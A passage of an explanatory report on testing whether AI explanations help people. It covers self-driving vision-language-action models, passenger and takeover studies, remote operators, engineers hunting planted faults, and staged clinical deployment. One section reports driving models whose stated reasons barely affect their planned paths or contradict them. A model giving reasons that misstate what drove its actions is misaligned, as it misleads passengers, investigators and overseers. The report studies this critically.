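AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but changing the meaning moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and driving weak. That judgement seems too harsh for Alpamayo-1.5, because blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison and the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average.

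A second test seems to reverse the ranking. Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which the model's text described a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance.

The two results are compatible. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and its text and path may both follow from that instruction without the text affecting the path. A passenger could still find such text useful as an announcement, but an investigator could not learn from it what caused the turn. Some of Alpamayo-1.5's mismatches may come from the method, since a car that moves slightly to the right on a road bending left can still end up to the left of where it started.

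Manalu and colleagues also removed the objects that the models had named as reasons. Their image-editing software erased shadows and reflections as well, which left a more natural picture than Kim and Canny's blank patches. The new text no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the reasons depend on what the cameras show. However, the new path did not always match the new text, and the researchers give an example of this but do not report how often it happened.

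A model that answers questions about a scene well may not drive well either. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about what would change a car's behaviour. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, these scores did not correlate with the accuracy of the predicted paths, although a comparison of so few models could detect only a strong correlation.

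Developers can train a driving model to generate text that matches its planned path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewarding the model when its text makes it more confident in that path than text implying a different manoeuvre would. This may make the text a more reliable guide to what the vehicle will do, but the text can match the path even when the manoeuvre is wrong.

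### Passengers

Wrong explanations can make people judge good driving as bad. Kaufman (2025), in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, asked 232 people to rate videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine drives in three versions. The driving was the same in all three, but the first version had a correct explanation, the second gave a wrong reason for the car's action, and the third misstated both the action and the reason. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the second version gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third stated that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

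| Response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The drop in confidence may be a sensible reaction, though Kaufman finds it surprising because the driving had not changed. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make a more dangerous mistake on the next street. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident.

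Every drive in the experiment included an explanation, so the results can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none, a comparison that matters to a taxi company. Suppose a correct explanation raised comfort by 0.2 points compared with no explanation. A wrong reason would then lower comfort by 0.91 points, and explanations would reduce average comfort if more than 18% of them gave a wrong reason. The study also had no drives that combined a sensible explanation with dangerous driving, the case in which misplaced confidence could hurt someone.

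In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) measured how well people understood a self-driving car's decisions. They first let 17 people question what they believed was a self-driving car, while a researcher typed the answers. They then divided 83 people into four groups, who watched driving videos with no explanation, a written explanation, answers to their questions, or both. People who had both understood the decisions better than those who had only the videos or only the answers. They report no such advantage over the written explanation alone, so a company that already provides one has little evidence that a chat function would add much.

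The clips in the first study actually came from recordings of human drivers, and the researcher answered from experts' notes about each clip. A real driving model might give less reliable answers. A closer test of passengers' decisions would use simulated rides, some with a developing fault, and compare how often people asked the car to stop with and without the explanation.

### Drivers who have to take over

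Takeover time runs from a warning, or from the moment a hazard comes into view, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if nothing changed:

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{distance to the obstacle}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

In a simulator experiment, Liang, Kästle and colleagues warned drivers seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead (*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 2025). At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 194 metres in that time. If a driver reacts after 2.5 seconds and the car has not slowed, 125 metres and 4.5 seconds remain.

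Researchers should record the lowest time to collision in each takeover, but a high value does not prove that the driver did well, because braking hard to avoid an obstacle may cause a collision from behind. Liang and colleagues therefore also recorded the strongest braking and acceleration and the largest steering angle. Lane deviation, the distance from the centre of the lane, measures how well the driver controls the car after the takeover. Researchers who count missed hazards should also count needless takeovers, because a driver who takes over very often will miss few hazards.

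Designers often hope that an explanation will improve drivers' situation awareness, which is their ability to perceive what is around them, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that better awareness may not be enough to make takeovers safer. They analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, who received no explanations, and tested whether adding situation awareness improved predictions based on age, experience and driving style. Adding it reduced the error by 9% when predicting how quickly drivers pressed the takeover button, but did not improve predictions of the lowest time to collision.

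Spare capacity, the driver's ability minus the demands of the task, was a better predictor of how sharply people steered, accelerated and braked. A display could therefore speed up a driver's first reaction without making the manoeuvre safer, and a display that takes effort to read might make the manoeuvre worse.

Awareness may matter more when the car gives no warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, in which the car fails to detect a hazard or plans a path into it without alerting the driver. They assigned 48 drivers in a simulator to four displays: a plain view of the road, boxes around detected objects, a line showing the planned path, or both boxes and line. Each driver faced six failures. During a failure, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the line might run through the pedestrian.

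Boxes alone raised awareness by 0.61 points compared with the plain view, against an average rating of 5.2. The line raised trust by 15.5 points and the combination raised it by 20.8, against an average of 45.7. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so the line made them more trusting of a system that had just failed, which is a poor result for a safety display.

The evidence on takeovers is weaker. No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully, but Wang and colleagues estimate that all three helped indirectly by raising awareness. The next table adds their direct and indirect estimates on their statistical model's scale, where zero means no difference from the plain view.

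| Display | Through awareness | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.43 | +0.01 | +0.44 |
| Planned path | +0.33 | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Both | +0.21 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

On these figures, the planned path did not improve takeovers overall. The boxes look more promising, but the direct estimates are very imprecise. Drivers also rated their awareness after the event, so those who had just avoided a crash may have rated it higher for that reason. The paper's results show lower awareness at night, but its discussion describes higher awareness and bases a theory of night-time vigilance on it.

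If one of these boxes is missing, the system has not detected the pedestrian. On an attention map, an uncoloured pedestrian may also be undetected, or other parts of the image may just have had higher weights, so a driver can't treat the missing colour as a warning. A developer who wants to help drivers catch silent failures therefore has a better reason to test boxes than attention maps.

Whatever the display, drivers need time to use it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from following or ignoring a car's advice, for example on whether to overtake. They then calculated the expected gain of each choice:

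$$\text{expected gain}=p\,G+(1-p)\,\bar{G}$$

p is the accuracy of the advice, G is the rated gain from the choice if the advice is right, and G with a bar is the gain if it is wrong. In simulator experiments with 54 participants each, drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds made close to the best possible choices. Drivers with less time tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car advised.

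The method evaluates choices using people's own ratings, so it can't show that those choices were safe. Still, it suggests that an explanation appearing three seconds before a crash will rarely change the decision. A display has to help earlier, and continuously visible boxes might do that.

### Remote operators

A remote operator might have to decide whether a stopped taxi can cross into the opposite lane to pass a delivery van. To test an explanation, a company could show all its operators the same camera views and proposed path, and add boxes or written reasons for a random half of the cases. Some proposed paths should be unsafe, for example because the car failed to detect a cyclist behind the van.

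The company should count unsafe paths approved and safe paths refused, and measure how long the taxi waits. If the explanation saves ten seconds per request but leads operators to approve one more unsafe path in every thousand, the time saved is unlikely to justify the added risk. The same test design would work for a drone operator approving a landing site or an air traffic controller considering a suggested change of course.

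### Engineers looking for faults

Engineers may gain the most from explanations because they have time to study and check them. But in the experiment with birds and dogs described earlier, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* found that participants judged the models mainly by whether their predictions were right, not by the heatmaps. Engineers who judged driving models this way would miss faults that rarely appear in ordinary traffic.

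Its successor, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models that had learned a planted pattern the user did not know about. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the pattern, especially when it was hard to see, as with a blurred background. Heatmaps could also wrongly suggest that a sound model relied on a planted pattern. An engineer using these explanations could therefore miss a real fault or waste time looking for one that does not exist.

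A company could test whether attention maps help its engineers find bugs by training some driving models with known faults and others without. One model might brake for a particular advertisement because the training videos always showed that advertisement near a junction. Another might follow tar lines instead of lane markings. At least one fault should be invisible in a single frame, such as a dependence on slight camera blur, because a trial with only visible faults would favour attention maps.

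Every engineer would get the ordinary logs of camera video, speed, steering, detected objects and past errors. For half of the models, chosen at random, they would also get the attention maps. The engineers should not know how many models are faulty or what kinds of fault to expect. A reported fault should count only if the engineer can reproduce the problem, for example by editing the advertisement out of the video and showing that the car no longer brakes. Without this rule, an engineer could get credit for naming whatever the heatmap highlights.

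For each condition, the next table shows invented results for 40 searches of faulty models and 40 of sound ones, assuming that each false lead takes five hours to rule out.

| Measure | Logs only | Logs and attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 20 | 24 |
| False leads | 6 | 18 |
| Hours searching | 200 | 180 |
| Hours ruling out false leads | 30 | 90 |
| Total hours | 230 | 270 |
| Hours per fault found | 11.5 | 11.3 |

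The maps would look clearly better if the company counted only search time and faults found, but the false leads cancel nearly all of that advantage. Still, the four extra faults took ten hours each, which is little time if one of them could have caused a crash.

Forty searches per condition are too few to establish this result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of faults found, the trial would need about 385 searches of faulty models in each condition, before allowing for differences between engineers and models. Detecting a rise from 50% to 75% would take about 55 per condition, so a company with a small team can detect only a large benefit.

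The trial could include a third condition with Kim and Canny's filtered maps, changed to keep any region that affects the steering. If these maps led engineers to follow fewer false leads and still find as many faults, the filtering would be worth its extra computing time. A similar trial could give crash investigators recordings of simulated crashes whose causes the researchers had planted. The investigators should be able to remove objects from a recording and rerun the model to confirm a suspected cause.

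## Deciding whether to deploy the explanation and checking it in use

An explanation that helped users in a controlled study may fail in a busy clinic or fraud department, where people can ignore it. An organisation can check whether it still helps by introducing it in four steps: a silent run, a small supervised live evaluation, a randomised comparison with and without the explanation, and continued monitoring.

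### From a silent run to a randomised comparison

In a silent run, the system processes current cases and logs its outputs, but staff do not see them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends this step for checking a model's accuracy at a new site, comparing its performance across groups of patients and estimating how many alerts it will produce. For an attention display, the hospital should also log the attention weights and repeat the removal tests on its own data. It might find that the heatmap often highlights a label printed by its own scanner, a fault that would not show up in a study of another hospital's images.

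In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the project team ran a trial with the AI's outputs hidden from clinicians and used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety case. Hospitals have little guidance on how to run such trials. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found large differences in how researchers conduct them and what they measure.

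Finding out how people react to a display requires a live evaluation, in which the decisions affect real patients, rather than a silent run. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting small, early evaluations of this kind. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, and 151 experts from 18 countries contributed to it.

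DECIDE-AI treats clinicians as participants alongside patients, because clinicians' experience can affect the results. It also covers safety, how the system fits into existing work, and how users' performance changes with practice. Developers may modify the system during the evaluation if they do so safely and report it, so a team could shorten a display that slows clinicians down and test it again.

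But a hospital could follow the whole checklist without learning whether the explanation helps. It makes a control group optional, since these studies are usually too small to measure effectiveness. The experts also left out items on interpretability and trust because they knew of no generally accepted way to measure either. The hospital should therefore add its own measures, such as how often clinicians open the explanation and whether they change a decision after reading it.

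A randomised comparison during normal work can then show whether the explanation still improves decisions when clinicians are free to skip it and have other patients waiting. All clinicians should see the prediction, and a random half should also see the explanation. Randomised trials of AI tools are possible even where resources are limited. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to test an AI support tool.

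If a hospital cannot randomise, it might use regression discontinuity, one of the alternatives that Poursoltan and colleagues list. For example, it could show the risk score for every patient but add the explanation only when the risk exceeds 30%. Patients at 29% and 31% should be very similar, so a jump in the quality of decisions at the threshold would probably come from the explanation. The result would apply only to patients near the threshold.

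DECIDE-AI applies to healthcare, but banks and vehicle developers use comparable steps. Banks run champion–challenger tests, in which a new model handles a share of live cases and the existing model handles the rest. To test an explanation, a bank would keep the same model for everyone and vary only the display. Vehicle developers run new software in shadow mode, recording what it would have done while a person or the existing software drives. They could also log attention maps in this mode, then show them to a few remote operators whose decisions a supervisor can overrule.

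### What changes in daily use

People may stop opening the display. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in Nature Medicine of SHAKED, a support tool built on several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one with the tool and one without. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, even though reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate and the researchers detected no adverse events. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

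Each additional hour on shift also reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but crowding later in the shift could have the same effect, and the fall in use over four weeks may be partly because the tool was no longer new. The study tested a whole tool, not an explanation, and use of an explanation that needs an extra click might fall even faster.

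Use of an AI tool doesn't always decline after it is introduced. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) followed an AI consultation tool at 16 Kenyan clinics, where its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. The clinics supported staff throughout the introduction, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much this support contributed.

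The developers added a one-paragraph version of the answers after complaints that the original was too long for a busy clinic, and clinicians increasingly chose the short version. Between February and September, the share of AI-assisted visits in which clinicians used only the long version fell from 16% to 9%. Clinicians were also more likely to skip the tool when a case seemed familiar, so they could miss its help when they were confident but wrong.

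Continued use doesn't guarantee that a display corrects mistakes. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian) surveyed 65 radiologists who had an AI overlay for head scans in their routine work. About half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it didn't. Seven said it saved time, and 19 would recommend keeping it. Some complained that the overlay arrived after they had dictated their report, which a silent run could have caught. These are opinions about a detection tool, so they don't show how often the overlay changed a diagnosis.

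A model can also become less accurate when the setting it is used in changes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the examples of new record software and a wealthier population moving into a hospital's area. An explanation that persuades people to follow the model does more harm after such a loss of accuracy.

Monitoring can mislead when the system changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 high-risk patients would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prompted by its alerts prevents deterioration in 20 of them. The model will appear to have overestimated the risk. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that such effects can look like a decline in the model's performance. They add that close agreement between users and the model may indicate either sensible reliance or over-reliance.

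A hospital could deal with part of this problem by continuing to show a small random group of clinicians only the prediction. If decisions got worse in both groups, the cause would probably be the model or the patients. If they got worse only among clinicians who saw the explanation, the hospital should suspect the display.

Retraining a model, like changing its random seed, can change its explanations as well as its predictions. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. Users learn from experience when to trust a model. In earlier research, updates disrupted that knowledge, and people and AI together performed worse until users adjusted. If two hospitals update their copies of a model separately, the copies may give different outputs for identical patients, which could confuse a doctor who works at both.

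Before each update, the hospital should run the old and new versions of the model on the same past cases and compare which items each one highlights. If many differ, it should repeat the removal tests and show clinicians some examples. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice, so these precautions are based more on reasoning than on proven results.

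### Cheaper alternatives

Showing simpler information alongside a prediction may help as much as an explanation. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge whether 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some of them also saw this accuracy figure, the model's confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

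The figure for similar individuals is a localised reliability signal, which measures how well the model performs on cases like this one. To produce it, Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to recognise where the main model made mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the share of correct predictions in the person's group, for example 82.5%.

The researchers chose the eight cases the model got wrong so that the confidence and similar-case figures were both reassuringly high in four and both low enough to serve as a warning in the other four. The last two columns below show participants' odds of following a wrong prediction, relative to the odds for participants who saw only the prediction.

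| Display | Correct decisions | Odds with a reassuring figure | Odds with a warning figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| With the model's confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Stating the overall accuracy made no clear difference to the score. Participants who saw the similar-case or confidence figures did significantly better than those without AI, although the researchers recruited the group without AI separately. Participants who saw the similar-case figure scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw the prediction alone, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −1 to 6 points.

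*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney et al.) describes this figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The results support this only in comparison with the confidence display, and that difference was not statistically significant. Participants who saw a reassuring similar-case figure were more likely to follow a wrong prediction than those who saw the prediction alone. The figure helped when it gave a warning, so its value depends on how often it warns of the model's mistakes. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which doctors seldom do.

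Behzad and colleagues did not test explanations based on features or attention. Cohen and colleagues compared predicted probabilities with written explanations in their visual puzzles. When the AI was right, people answered correctly 75.8% of the time with probabilities and 84.2% with text. When it was wrong, they answered correctly 37.5% of the time with probabilities and 16.2% with text. The AI was wrong 40% of the time, so overall accuracy was 60.5% with probabilities and 57.0% with text, and neither clearly improved on the prediction alone. If people behaved the same way with a model that was wrong only 10% of the time, accuracy would be 77% with text and 72% with probabilities. A hospital should therefore compare the alternatives at its own model's error rate.

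Explanations also take time to read. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), they did not significantly improve referral decisions over the prediction alone, but the median time per case was about 18% longer.

Another option that takes little work is to give clinicians a short instruction on what to do when they disagree with the model. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts and found that the clinicians cared more about getting guidance they could act on than about technical transparency.

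### Four possible decisions

Before the randomised comparison, the organisation should decide how large a gain would be useful and how serious each kind of mistake is. It can then choose one of four outcomes.

| Decision | Evidence that warrants it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The confidence interval excludes a loss, the likely gain justifies the cost, the harm from wrong predictions is acceptable, and people keep using the display |
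| Deploy for some users | A group named in the registered plan meets the same standard, and further data confirm the result |
| Keep for audit only | Front-line users show no clear net benefit, but engineers or auditors find more real faults with the display |
| Remove | Neither front-line users nor engineers and auditors show a clear benefit |

If a cheaper alternative works equally well, the organisation should use it. It should describe a display as showing the model's reasons only if the display has passed the removal tests. Users' experience alone is a poor basis for deciding who gets the explanation, because the medical imaging studies disagreed about who benefits.

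### An invented case

Suppose a hospital tests a timeline of contributions with cardiologists who decide which patients need a heart scan. All of them see the patient's record and a risk score, and a random half also see the timeline. The hospital has decided that a gain of 2 percentage points would be useful and that a missed case of heart failure is five times as bad as a needless scan.

The cardiologists make the right decision for 80% of patients when they see only the score and for 82% when they also see the timeline. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 5, so the timeline may have no effect or a very useful one.

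A manager might argue for deploying it anyway, since the best estimate is two more correct decisions per 100 patients. That would be reasonable if all mistakes were equally serious and the timeline cost little. But the model is wrong for 15% of patients, and the timeline raised accuracy by 3.5 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the model was wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the change in correct decisions is

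$$850\times0.035-150\times0.065=29.75-9.75=20$$

Suppose the 29.75 additional correct decisions are needless scans avoided, and the 9.75 additional mistakes are missed cases of heart failure. Counting each missed case five times gives

$$29.75-5\times9.75=-19$$

By the hospital's own standard, the best estimate is now that the timeline does as much harm as 19 needless scans. This estimate is as uncertain as the gain in accuracy, but it removes the manager's reason for deploying the timeline before the evidence is clear.

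Junior cardiologists gained 4 points, with an interval from a loss of 2 to a gain of 10. The hospital had not planned to analyse them separately, and the interval includes a loss, so the hospital should not deploy the timeline just for them.

The vendor's engineers, however, found 41 of 55 planted faults with the timeline and 27 of 55 without it, and they followed no more false leads with it than without it. The hospital should therefore keep the timeline for audit only and leave it off the cardiologists' screens.

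A larger trial could change this decision. The hospital would need about 4.6 times as many decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. It should report needless scans and missed heart failure separately, and add a group that sees the risk score alongside the model's accuracy on similar patients.
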